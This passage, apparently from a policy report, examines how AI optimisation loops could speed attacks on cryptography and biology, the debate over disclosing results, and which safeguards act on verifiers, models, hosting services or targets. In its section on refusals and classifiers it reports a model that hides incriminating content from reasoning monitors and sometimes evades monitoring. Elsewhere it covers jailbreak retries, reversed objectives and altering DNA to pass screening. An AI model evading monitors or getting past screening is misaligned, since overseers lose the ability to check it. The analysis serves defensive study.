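For the quantum circuits, this part of the barrier is still high. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes today's quantum computers as too small and error-prone to defeat strong encryption. In the same dispute over the prize, Gidney put the error rate at about one per thousand gates, whereas an attack on a real key needs billions. At that rate, even a circuit of 10,000 gates would finish without an error about once in 22,000 tries.

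Closing this gap requires error correction, which is still under development. A run of a billion gates needs an error rate about a million times lower than one per thousand, so the contest's gains are small compared with the improvement still needed. A better circuit reduces the number of error-corrected qubits and gates an attacker would need, but the attacker would still need a quantum computer that can provide them.

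The first organisation to own a suitable machine will probably be a large company or a government, which could hire specialists to design the circuit. An amateur would still be unable to carry out the attack, and their contribution would matter mainly if it saved the owner time or allowed the attack to run on a smaller machine.

Anthropic's attacks are also far from causing harm, since neither threatens a system in use. In software security, the step from a working attack to harm can be much shorter, because an exploit may run on the same kind of computer used to find it. Agents that make exploits easier to write therefore remove a larger share of the total barrier than agents do in quantum computing, although other defences may still stop an attacker.

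### What controlled studies have found

None of the evidence discussed so far compares similar people working with and without AI. Two biology studies from 2026 made this comparison with novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out real laboratory tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the result can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

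The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. It compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with language models did better than these experts on three. The models working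 alone often did better than the novices using them.

Optimisation loops are closer to the second study because the work is done on a computer. They may help novices even more. The verifier's results show which candidates to keep, and an agent that runs by itself doesn't depend on the novice to use it well. Both studies also predate the current models, which are considerably stronger.

But their numbers don't transfer directly. The computer-based problems had known answers, while a loop is usually looking for something better than anyone has found, so accuracy on those problems doesn't show how far a novice could improve a good circuit. A ratio for ECDSA.Fail might be very large because most people can't write a reversible circuit without help, even if the novices with agents made only small improvements. A useful trial would give programmers with no quantum training the same verifier, starting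 circuit and budget, let half use agents, and compare the two groups' best circuits after a week.

### Contributing a part and doing the whole

The laboratory trial shows why help with one task may not help much with a whole project. Most people with language models managed the cell culture, but very few finished everything. As a simple model, suppose that an attack has six independent parts and that someone has a 50% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all six is

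0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

If an agent makes the coding certain to succeed, the chance doubles to about 3.1%. If the verifier also makes checking certain, the chance doubles again to 6.25%. But if the last part is impossible because the necessary machine doesn't exist, the chance is zero, however much the other parts improve.

An open contest works differently, because each person only has to improve one thing. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of finding a useful improvement, the chance that at least one of them does is

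1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Contributors' chances of success aren't independent, since many use the same models and read the same papers. Still, a group can make steady progress even if no member could do the whole project. The fact that more than 100 people contributed to a circuit is therefore not evidence that each of them could have designed it alone.

A ready-made verifier helps in both cases, but it does much more for the contributor:

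| Part | Contributor to an open contest | One person attempting the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The organisers have done it | The verifier points to one promising target |
| Having the idea | One small idea is enough | Needs all the main ideas, though some may be public |
| Writing the code | Agents edit a working circuit | Agents also have to build everything around the circuit |
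| Checking | The verifier covers the whole task | The verifier covers one component |
| Paying | Many people share the cost | One person or group pays for whatever isn't public |
| Causing harm | Not part of the task | Needs suitable hardware and a target |

The checking row is easy to overlook. The contest's verifier tests only a single point addition. Long and colleagues list the lookup tables, the full sequence of additions, the Fourier transforms and the output processing as parts that still have to be assembled and tested together. The program then needs error correction and has to be adapted to a particular machine. An agent could help with all of this, but someone working alone would have to find or build a separate check for each stage, and know enough to tell whether each check was the right one.

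## Does publishing results and verifiers help attackers or defenders more?

Someone who wants to build the whole attack can start from the contest's public circuits, verifier and notes on what failed, but the people who have to replace elliptic-curve cryptography can read the same material. In March 2026 Google tried to tell defenders what they needed to know without helping attackers. The researcher who found the secret improvement has since concluded that Google should not try this again.

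### The case for withholding

Google's quantum group used to publish its attack research in full, including its best methods for breaking RSA, another widely used public-key system. Babbush and colleagues argue that this has become too risky. In their view, defenders need to know how large a quantum computer an attack would take, because anyone who overestimates the size will think they can wait to replace their cryptography, but only attackers need the circuit itself. Replacing cryptography takes years, so a circuit published now could still be useful when the first capable machine arrives.

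Information that helps defenders is easier to separate from information that helps attackers in cryptography than in ordinary software. To fix a bug, programmers usually have to know where it is, which is also most of what an attacker wants to know. But a bank can replace its elliptic-curve signatures without seeing anyone's attack circuit, because the replacement algorithms already exist and are the same whichever circuit the attacker has.

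But Babbush and Neven regard an estimate published without evidence as a possible attack in itself, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The group therefore added the zero-knowledge proof. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable answer, in principle, to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

### How far the comparison with software bugs goes

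Babbush and colleagues claim coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a precedent. It grew out of a long dispute between people who wanted to keep security flaws secret and people who wanted to publish them at once. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, waits while the maker fixes it, and then publishes. Some security teams, including Google's own Project Zero, set strict deadlines. The wait is usually a few months but can be longer for hardware flaws or problems that require changes to technical standards. Babbush and colleagues put elliptic-curve cryptography in this hard-to-fix group.

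Google consulted the US government before it published, but the comparison with disclosing a software flaw is weak in several ways. The maker of flawed software can issue a fix, but no company can do that for Bitcoin. Its users would have to agree on a new signature scheme, and each owner would then have to move their coins.

It is also unclear how long researchers should wait before publishing. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are locked by an old kind of script that exposes the public key, and Babbush and colleagues think there may be as many as 2.3 million dormant, vulnerable coins in total. Owners who have lost their private keys can't move their coins to safety, so researchers who waited until every coin was safe might never publish.

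Finally, the flaw isn't secret. Shor published the basic attack in 1994, and Google was hiding only a way to run it with far fewer resources. Any other team could find the same improvement, or a different one, and Google had no way to agree a publication date with teams it didn't know about.

### Aaronson's changing views

Babbush and colleagues note that Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher, has swung between recommending total secrecy and full openness. In April, Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that his early reaction to Google's plan was to think of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists who worked out in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and didn't publish the answer.

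The cryptographers and security experts whom Aaronson most respects rejected the analogy, replying that their field has decades of experience with this question and that the answer is to publish. They added that if this frightens people who still use vulnerable systems, perhaps those people need to be frightened. The two cases also differ in that users of a weak signature scheme can switch to another, while a city could not have protected itself by learning the critical mass of uranium.

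Aaronson also doubted that the proof would help much. Once other groups knew that a smaller circuit existed, they might soon find it.

### Gidney's three reasons

Gidney was easy to persuade that the proof was a good idea. He thinks a quantum computer that can break these keys is unlikely in the next few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If one does appear that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and publishing attack details might help attackers more than defenders.

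On 1 June 2026, the day Schrottenloher's circuits became public, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and drew a different conclusion: "We should just publish openly." By then the benefits of the proof looked negligible. Gidney gave three reasons to expect the same failure in future, even for a team whose earlier papers had not revealed the idea.

One argument is that secrecy draws attention. Gidney estimates that a well-publicised secret could easily multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to the ECDSA.Fail contest, which attracted more than 100 contributors. But Schrottenloher already specialised in this problem, so the extra attention explains the contest better than it explains how the secret got out. An open paper would also have drawn attention, and would have revealed the circuit on the first day. Attention is therefore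 mainly a reason to publish nothing rather than a proof, but publishing nothing would have left defenders without the estimate.

Gidney's next reason is Aaronson's point that people search better when they know a solution exists. The first commenter on Aaronson's post recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system but held back the details, and somebody else worked them out within a week.

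This is the most serious objection to Google's approach, because the hint comes from the estimate, not the proof. Other researchers can learn what is possible from any credible figure, so a team can't give defenders the figure without also giving attackers the hint. It is less certain how much the hint helps. Schrottenloher could find the method in Google's earlier papers, and a method that earlier papers didn't point to might stay secret longer.

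The last reason is coercion. A proof hides the solution but reveals who knows it, and so whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that once quantum computers can break real keys, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to run the attack with far fewer resources. This is a danger only if a capable machine exists, very few people know the secret, and threatening one of them is easier than rediscovering it. In March 2026 no such machine existed, and by June anyone could download an equally good circuit. A signed paper with an estimate but no proof would also have identified the people to threaten, though with more doubt about whether they knew the secret. The argument is stronger for a secret that works on computers people already own.

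### The charge of censorship and the case for openness

Justin Drake, another co-author of Google's paper, has alleged that the secrecy amounted to censorship. Gidney's account of a compromise supports a milder claim. Gidney doesn't say who objected to publishing, or whether they could have blocked an open paper if there had been no agreement. Either way, outsiders couldn't examine the circuits.

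Drake and the other organisers of ECDSA.Fail, by contrast, published everything. Long and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that their circuits perform only one step of an attack. They say they published to support reproducible research, realistic assessments of risk and a timely move to post-quantum cryptography.

A result too incomplete to help attackers also gives defenders less information about when an attack will be possible. But defenders can act on a rough estimate years ahead, while attackers can do nothing until every part works, so an incomplete result should help defenders first.

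The defence comes from interested parties, since several of the paper's authors work for blockchain companies. These companies benefit if Ethereum and similar systems prepare in time, and could suffer if customers panic. On the other hand, Gidney and Tanuj Khattar reviewed drafts of the paper. Both know Google's secret circuits and were on the team that had withheld one, but by then they were helping other people explain better circuits.

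### What was a two-month delay worth?

A delay like Google's protects people only if, without it, an attacker would have used the circuit during that time or finished building an attack sooner.

A simple calculation shows how unlikely this was. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a capable quantum computer within five years, spread evenly over the 60 months. The chance that it arrives in any particular two months is

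10% × 2/60 ≈ 0.3%.

The true figure for April and May 2026 was practically zero because the machines were far too small and error-prone. Long and colleagues cite a forecast that a full attack will become possible between 2027 and 2033, a range so wide that two months make little difference.

The delay might still have slowed someone designing a machine for the purpose. But that person would mostly need to know how many qubits to build and how many gates to run, and Google had published limits on both.

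Defenders gained little from the two months either, because they had the estimate from the first day. They lost more time before the announcement. Gidney found the improvement about a year before June 2026, so for roughly ten months Google knew that an attack would need about a tenth of the resources previously estimated, while the people planning defences did not. Gidney often takes months to write up a result, so some of this delay was ordinary. Gidney doesn't say how much of the delay came from the dispute over publishing.

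Those months can matter a lot for encrypted messages. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the US National Security Agency has revealed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A warning that makes senders switch encryption schemes sooner protects every message they send after the switch, whereas hiding an attack circuit doesn't protect messages that have already been copied. Signatures are different because a forger needs a working machine while people still trust the old scheme.

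To accept the proof, readers had to trust code in which Trail of Bits found serious bugs. It is hard to tell whether Google's estimate led anyone to replace their cryptography sooner, because government deadlines and progress in hardware were also reasons to do so.

### Does a public verifier help attackers more?

A published circuit is a single result, but a published verifier helps people produce more circuits, as the ECDSA.Fail contest showed. Whoever builds the first quantum computer capable of running the contest's circuits can use them for free.

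Whoever builds the machine will probably be a government or a large company, though, and either could have written its own simulator and run its own agents in private. The public contest gives defenders a rough idea of what such a group might already have. Without it, defenders might still be planning around Google's figures from March. For this problem, a public verifier probably helps defenders more, because the attackers who need it most are the least likely to own the machine.

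That reasoning depends on the machine being rare. If an attack runs on an ordinary laptop, a public verifier could help thousands of people who couldn't have written one themselves, and they could use any attack they found the same day. Defenders would then need to know how quickly they could fix the weakness before deciding whether to publish the verifier.

### Publishing while there is still time to change

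In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* named the targets of its two attacks and explained the methods, because neither attack affected a system in use. Nobody had to replace HAWK when it left the US standards process, because nobody depended on it yet.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers. The world is moving from old public-key algorithms to new ones, so people can still easily drop a weak candidate and gain confidence in the ones that survive. Green adds the important exception that AI might undermine all the hard problems that public-key cryptography could rely on.

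The next case was more awkward because it concerned schemes that were already standards. In November, Anthropic privately shared drafts of papers on lattice cryptography with outside cryptographers and the US government. The main result was a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind two post-quantum standards faster than existing attacks do. It is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and at real sizes it is far slower.

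*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how rumours spread before the papers came out. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on major cryptographic discoveries. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who claimed to have been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. He had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone who guessed the title could confirm the guess. Somebody had recovered it by the next morning. Google's proof also included a hash, but it was the hash of a circuit with millions of instructions, which nobody could guess.

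Anthropic published the papers that evening, and a newly formed group of more than 20 cryptographers confirmed that the results posed no practical threat. One critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed the panic on the weeks of secrecy. Knodel (2026) wrote in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people should have waited patiently for an orderly disclosure.

Both views have merit. Outside experts needed time to check the result, and publishing their verdict calmed people. But the leak caused alarm because people learned from it that a discovery existed, but not how limited it was. A short private review with a publication date announced in advance might have led to fewer rumours.

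### The December announcement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They see no immediate threat to the public.

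They did not name any algorithm. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

News reports differ on what else the government wanted. According to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German coverage, uses the word "pause" but describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

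A full suspension would stop the companies from finding further weaknesses, including ones that defenders need to know about. Small, closely supervised teams could keep looking, and fewer people would be able to leak the results, but the teams would find it harder to consult academics like those who assessed the lattice papers. The companies appear to be continuing their tests.

In defence of this, they cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes caution and coordination in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Cryptography also owes much of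 its strength to decades of open attempts to break it.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in continuing to develop their models. But the argument depends on how far behind other researchers are, not on anyone's motives. A pause would deprive defenders of a warning, and that would be its main effect if a rival could find the same weaknesses within weeks. If a rival needed two years, the pause would also mean that there was no finished attack for anyone to steal in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could repeat them, though both companies have exceptionally strong models.

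If other people will eventually make the discovery, withholding the method can only delay its misuse, and the delay is useful only if people replace the vulnerable systems before it ends.

### What each disclosure gave away

The 2026 disclosures revealed different combinations of four things: that an attack exists, what it attacks, how it works, and a way to test similar attacks.

| Disclosure | Existence | Target | Method | Verifier |
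|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | Supported by a proof, with limits on size | Named | Withheld | Published |
| ECDSA.Fail, from May | Shown by the circuits | Named | Published | Published |
| Anthropic on HAWK and AES, July | Explained in papers | Named | Published | Key recovery tests the HAWK attack, but no single test covers AES |
| Anthropic on lattices, November | Explained in papers after private review | Named | Published | Readers can check the mathematical proofs |
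| OpenAI and Anthropic, December | Stated, with support from officials | Not named | Withheld | None |

Google and the two AI companies all withheld their methods, but Google gave outsiders a precise target, two sets of limits and a program to score their attempts. The December announcement gave them much less, so rediscovery should be slower than it was for Google's circuits, although the exclusion of the post-quantum standards points towards the older public-key systems.

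Defensive measures can further narrow down where the weakness is. On 3 December, two days before the announcement, Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, an elliptic curve widely used on the web. This doesn't show that the weakness is in P-256, since the quantum threat is reason enough to replace it. But companies can't protect their customers without changing something, and outsiders can see what they change. Gidney describes secrets as contagious, because keeping one requires keeping others.

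OpenAI and Anthropic could not have avoided this problem by copying Google's proof. They would have had to publish the program behind the proof, which would have revealed the algorithm under attack and might have given other people's agents a reward function. Instead, the public has to rely on the companies and on officials such as Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. Google's team had turned down a similar arrangement.

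The secrecy also makes planning harder. An organisation with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first and can only follow the general advice to hurry.

A delay may matter much more here than it did in March. The companies have not said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If it would run on ordinary computers, an attacker who learned the method could use it immediately, and even two months of secrecy could prevent real harm. But the secret may have to last much longer. The two companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and American and British authorities have set a goal of early 2031 for wider use. The 2017 secret lasted a week and Google's lasted two months, though in both cases outsiders had more information to work from.

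The cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers also want AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks would mainly show attackers what not to try, but they are particularly useful to defenders, who have to choose replacements and want to know which ones have survived a serious attempt.

### Using the same loop for defence

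People can also use an optimisation loop to strengthen defences. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a contest for this, better.codes, on 20 August. It works much like ECDSA.Fail, but its score measures how much security somebody has proved.

SNARKs are short proofs that a computer has carried out a calculation correctly. One family relies on hash functions, which makes it a good candidate for resisting quantum attacks, and Ethereum plans to depend on it. These systems aim for 128 bits of security, meaning a cheat would have about a 1 in 2^128 chance of getting a false statement accepted. So far, that figure depends partly on conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, a way of adding redundancy to data so that errors show up. If the conjectures are wrong, the systems could be weaker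 than their designers think.

The contest takes one precisely defined case and asks for a proof of as many bits as possible:

score = bits of security proved if the proof is valid, and no score if it is not.

A program first checks that the theorem matches a fixed statement, so nobody can win by proving something easier. Lean then checks the proof. This rules out the kind of test-set selection that affected ECDSA.Fail. When the contest accepts a proof, the new lemmas and techniques in it go into the shared code, along with any results showing that an approach can't work.

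A higher score gives an attacker nothing to use. It makes an existing system more trustworthy without changing it, and any user can confirm the result with the public verifier. The Ethereum Foundation also points to snark.fast, a contest to make post-quantum proofs faster to produce. Babbush and colleagues note that post-quantum schemes take substantially more resources than the elliptic-curve schemes they replace, a practical obstacle that faster proofs could help with.

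Even defensive research can uncover an attack. The foundation's related Proximity Prize offers rewards for proving or disproving the conjectures. A disproof could show that systems already in use are less secure than their designers intended, in which case its discoverer would have to decide whom to tell first.

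## What safeguards have been proposed, and which part of the loop does each act on?

Safeguards meant to stop an optimisation loop from improving an attack can act on the verifier that scores candidates, the model that proposes them, the service that hosts the work, or the system under attack. AI companies designed most current safeguards to stop people from using chatbots and coding agents for hacking. These safeguards affect optimisation loops only because the loops use the same models.

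| Acts on | Safeguard | Designed for optimisation loops? | In use? | Would it have changed the quantum case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Restricted access, query limits, pass-or-fail answers | Yes, but to prevent cheating | Against cheating, yes | Slightly, by delaying the contest |
| Model | Refusals and misuse classifiers | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Model | Tiered access for vetted users | No | Yes, for hacking | Very little |
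| Model | Removing hazardous training data | No | Yes, at Moonshot | Probably not |
| Service | Customer checks, logging, review of objectives | No, but it suits them | Yes, for some hacking work | No, because participants ran their own loops |
| Laboratory supplies | Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes, at many suppliers | Doesn't apply |
| Target | Post-quantum cryptography | No | Partly | Yes, once it is complete |

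### The verifier

The owner of a verifier can keep it on a server and choose who may submit candidates, limit how often they submit, or return only pass or fail. People who run loops already use similar measures against cheating. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve customers to keep the scoring code where the model can't read it, and CryptanalysisBench keeps its secret keys in a separate container. The same measures could keep a useful score away from attackers, but nobody tried this in the quantum case, where Google published its simulator and ECDSA.Fail published its evaluator. Long and colleagues say that the contest had no formal entry requirements and that anyone can rerun its record circuits offline.

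A limit on submissions would slow a loop. At ten checks a day, the 700 experiments that Karpathy's agent ran in two days would take 70 days. A limit would also have stopped participants from searching for a set of tests that a faulty circuit happens to pass, since a circuit with the July record's error rate needs about 34 million attempts on average to find one.

Restricting a verifier to pass-or-fail answers does not stop users from finding out whether a new candidate beats the current best if they can set the limits themselves. The owner would therefore have to fix the limits. If the limits had been fixed at Google's published figures, every improvement to the contest's starting circuit would have failed until one matched those figures.

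But participants could have got round all of this by writing their own verifier, since the formulas for adding points are public. Restricting a verifier protects most when it contains something outsiders can't easily reproduce, such as a toxicity predictor trained on unpublished measurements, and Google's simulator contained nothing like that.

Restrictions also make it harder for the public to verify results, which is why Google published its simulator. If Google had kept the program on its own server and announced that the secret circuit had passed, the public would have had to trust Google. Outsiders also need access to find mistakes, as Trail of Bits did with Google's code. Ding and colleagues cite a similar argument that limiting outside evaluators' access to AI models can make them miss more problems in safety tests and weaken trust in the results.

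In the quantum case, restricting the verifier would have given little protection and considerably reduced trust. Gidney traces the first reconstruction of Google's circuits to the team's earlier papers, which the restriction would not have hidden. Eigen Labs would have had to write its own simulator and persuade people that it was fair, which would probably have delayed ECDSA.Fail by weeks rather than years.

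### Refusals and misuse classifiers

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and run classifiers that look for misuse in what users ask and what the models do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

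In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A determined user can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. In practice, repeated attempts may also expose the user. OpenAI applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers high-risk, and its monitoring of those accounts can connect separate conversations.

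Those tests covered hacking, so they provide little evidence about quantum circuits. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Of the model controls, these safeguards come closest to the problem in ECDSA.Fail, but the companies didn't specify in their statement what the safeguards will block.

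Deciding what to block will be hard, because an agent working on part of an attack may never see the whole. Some participants in ECDSA.Fail used a coordinating agent that gave each worker a single idea to try. Of the 400 changes that Long and colleagues classified, 149 limited a comparison or other arithmetic to the bits that could affect the result. A request to do that looks like ordinary engineering, and often is, because quantum programs for chemistry use the same adders and multipliers as attack circuits.

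The rarity of harmful tasks makes the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every million coding tasks contribute to an attack circuit, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In every million tasks, it would flag nine harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, so a company that stopped every flagged task would mostly interrupt ordinary customers.

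OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security and long-running agent tasks. Most optimisation loops fit that description. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A loop improving warehouse routes overnight could therefore be interrupted.

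A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning to work out what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this kind of monitoring has become less reliable. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in adversarial tests where researchers asked it to, and a person using a loop for an attack could give the same instruction.

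If the December safeguards had existed in May, a model might have refused to work in a project named after the signature scheme it targeted. Refusing would have hindered people trying to estimate the threat, which was one of the contest's stated purposes. The model would probably still have helped anyone who described the task as reducing the gate count of modular arithmetic.

### Tiered access for vetted users

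Blanket refusals hinder defenders because they need to find the same flaws as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users access to more permissive models.

Daybreak has had two tiers since August. According to SiliconANGLE, people with Daybreak Blue can scan their own code for flaws, test whether a fix works and analyse malicious files. To find out whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable, they need Daybreak Red, which uses a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI reviews each application and considers who the person is, what they intend to use it for and how much they could contribute to security. Individuals must be at least 18.

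Some customers get help from an approved security company instead of using the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says the security company keeps control of the model, and the safeguards can include identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

OpenAI was even stricter with Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use it for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and Daybreak Blue users were to get them later.

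Commercial pressure pushes companies to loosen these controls. In Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic says that updated versions of its models should intervene about 60% less often in some users' hacking-related sessions, and 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Customers had complained about refusals. Their complaints are good evidence that the controls hinder legitimate users, but they don't show how many attackers the controls stop. If the updated classifiers intervene less often only because they make fewer mistakes, the change doesn't weaken protection.

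Tiered access would have done little in the ECDSA.Fail contest. Participants used ordinary coding agents, and the main results up to July came before Astra's release. The contributors from universities and blockchain companies are the kind of people a vetting programme would approve. An age limit of 18 might have excluded a few teenagers, but it would not have kept the method secret.

### Removing hazardous training data

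A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training, so the model never learns it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

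The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. General programming skill may explain most of the remaining improvement, since an agent that can read code and test ideas may find a flaw without having studied attacks. These results come from one model and one test, and removing more material might have had a larger effect.

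Data removal would be even harder to apply to quantum circuits. A developer would have to leave out much of the published work on reversible arithmetic, which other quantum programs also need. Even then, an agent with internet access could still read the papers. The agents in ECDSA.Fail took the record-and-replay method from a published paper, which suggests they relied more on what they could look up than on what they already knew.

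### What open-weight models change

Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make the model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Developers can't monitor those copies, check who is using them or recall them if somebody finds a danger. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

Removing data holds up better than training a model to refuse, because it is harder to restore a missing skill than to remove a refusal. Someone who has the missing material and enough computing power can still restore some of the skill with further training. This durability matters particularly for Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the model led open-weight models on an independent index a month later.

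Controls on the leading companies' models can therefore delay misuse while open models catch up, though the length of the delay depends on the task. On CryptanalysisBench in July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke about three-quarters as many schemes as Claude Mythos 5 among those with known practical attacks, but well under half as many among the rest.

A good verifier can shorten this delay by letting a weaker model make up for poor suggestions by making more of them. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with AlphaEvolve on one inequality, but not on a harder problem. Restricting the strongest models should therefore matter most where progress needs a difficult new idea, and least for the small savings that made up most of the accepted changes in ECDSA.Fail.

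### Hosted optimisation services

A company that runs optimisation loops for customers can notice misuse more easily than one that answers separate requests. Each project has a single objective, so one review of it at the start could cover thousands of candidate programs. The company could check who the customer is, ask what the score measures, keep a log and repeat the review if the task changes. OpenAI's rules for its security partners already combine several of these checks, though for hacking work rather than optimisation in general.

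Google's AlphaEvolve service is designed so that the customer keeps the verifier and sends back only the scores. Google can see the task description and the candidate programs, but not how the customer calculated the scores. A customer could therefore reverse the objective inside the verifier, as the researchers did in the toxicity experiment. A reviewer at Google would have to notice the reversal from the candidate programs or require the customer to share the scoring code.

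Google's general policy on generative AI, which presumably covers AlphaEvolve, bans using its products to compromise the security of other people's services but allows exceptions for scientific work. A better quantum circuit probably would not break this rule, since no existing machine could use the circuit against anyone. A rule about the project's purpose would be clearer. For example, Google could require approval for any project whose score measures how hard a cipher is to break. That would also cover most academic cryptanalysis, so approval would have to be quick.

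Customers may resist more inspection because the programs they want to improve are often trade secrets. Axios reports that Anthropic initially required storage of business customers' data, then introduced a system that monitors how they use its models without storing it. Such a system could help with privacy, but a pattern of misuse spread over weeks is harder to detect without a record of the work.

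None of this would have affected the quantum contest, because the participants ran agents in their own harnesses. Vetting the customers of hosted services would matter more in fields where the service also supplies something people can't easily get elsewhere, such as a private model or specialised data.

### Managed access and screening in biology

Biology offers more places to intervene, because a design on a computer does no harm until somebody makes it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the need for hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to pick up outside professional settings, has historically been one of the main safeguards. The laboratory trial with novices is some evidence that this barrier still held in 2025.

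Under managed access, developers keep their most capable biological design tools on their own servers, check who wants to use them and log what each user does. This is the same idea as Daybreak, and it burdens legitimate researchers in similar ways. It works only for tools that developers haven't already published, and academic groups often release theirs in full so that others can reproduce their results.

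Screening happens later, when someone orders the material. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many suppliers already do this. Screening works even if the design came from an open-weight model on a private computer. But a dangerous customer may look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and DNA screening doesn't cover toxic chemicals made without DNA, for which the nearest equivalent is control over the ingredients.

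*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that someone could alter a dangerous sequence to get it past automated screening that relies on predictive models, and recommends using several models and updating them continually. A screening program that gives anyone unlimited instant answers could serve as the verifier in an optimisation loop that searches for such alterations. Restricting access, limiting queries and withholding detailed scores would make that search harder. These measures are more useful here than for point addition, because outsiders can't easily rebuild a screening system that uses private data.

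Ethics boards may also have to review many more experiment proposals written by AI systems. The same paper suggests that software could do a first check of low-risk studies that follow a standard template, so that reviewers have more time for difficult ones.

Quantum computing doesn't yet have an equivalent of a DNA order, which the supplier can screen before filling. If the first machine powerful enough to break real cryptographic keys is available for hire, its owner could check what customers want to run on it. That would be easier than controlling every copy of a circuit, but it wouldn't work if the owner were the attacker.

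### Removing the weakness

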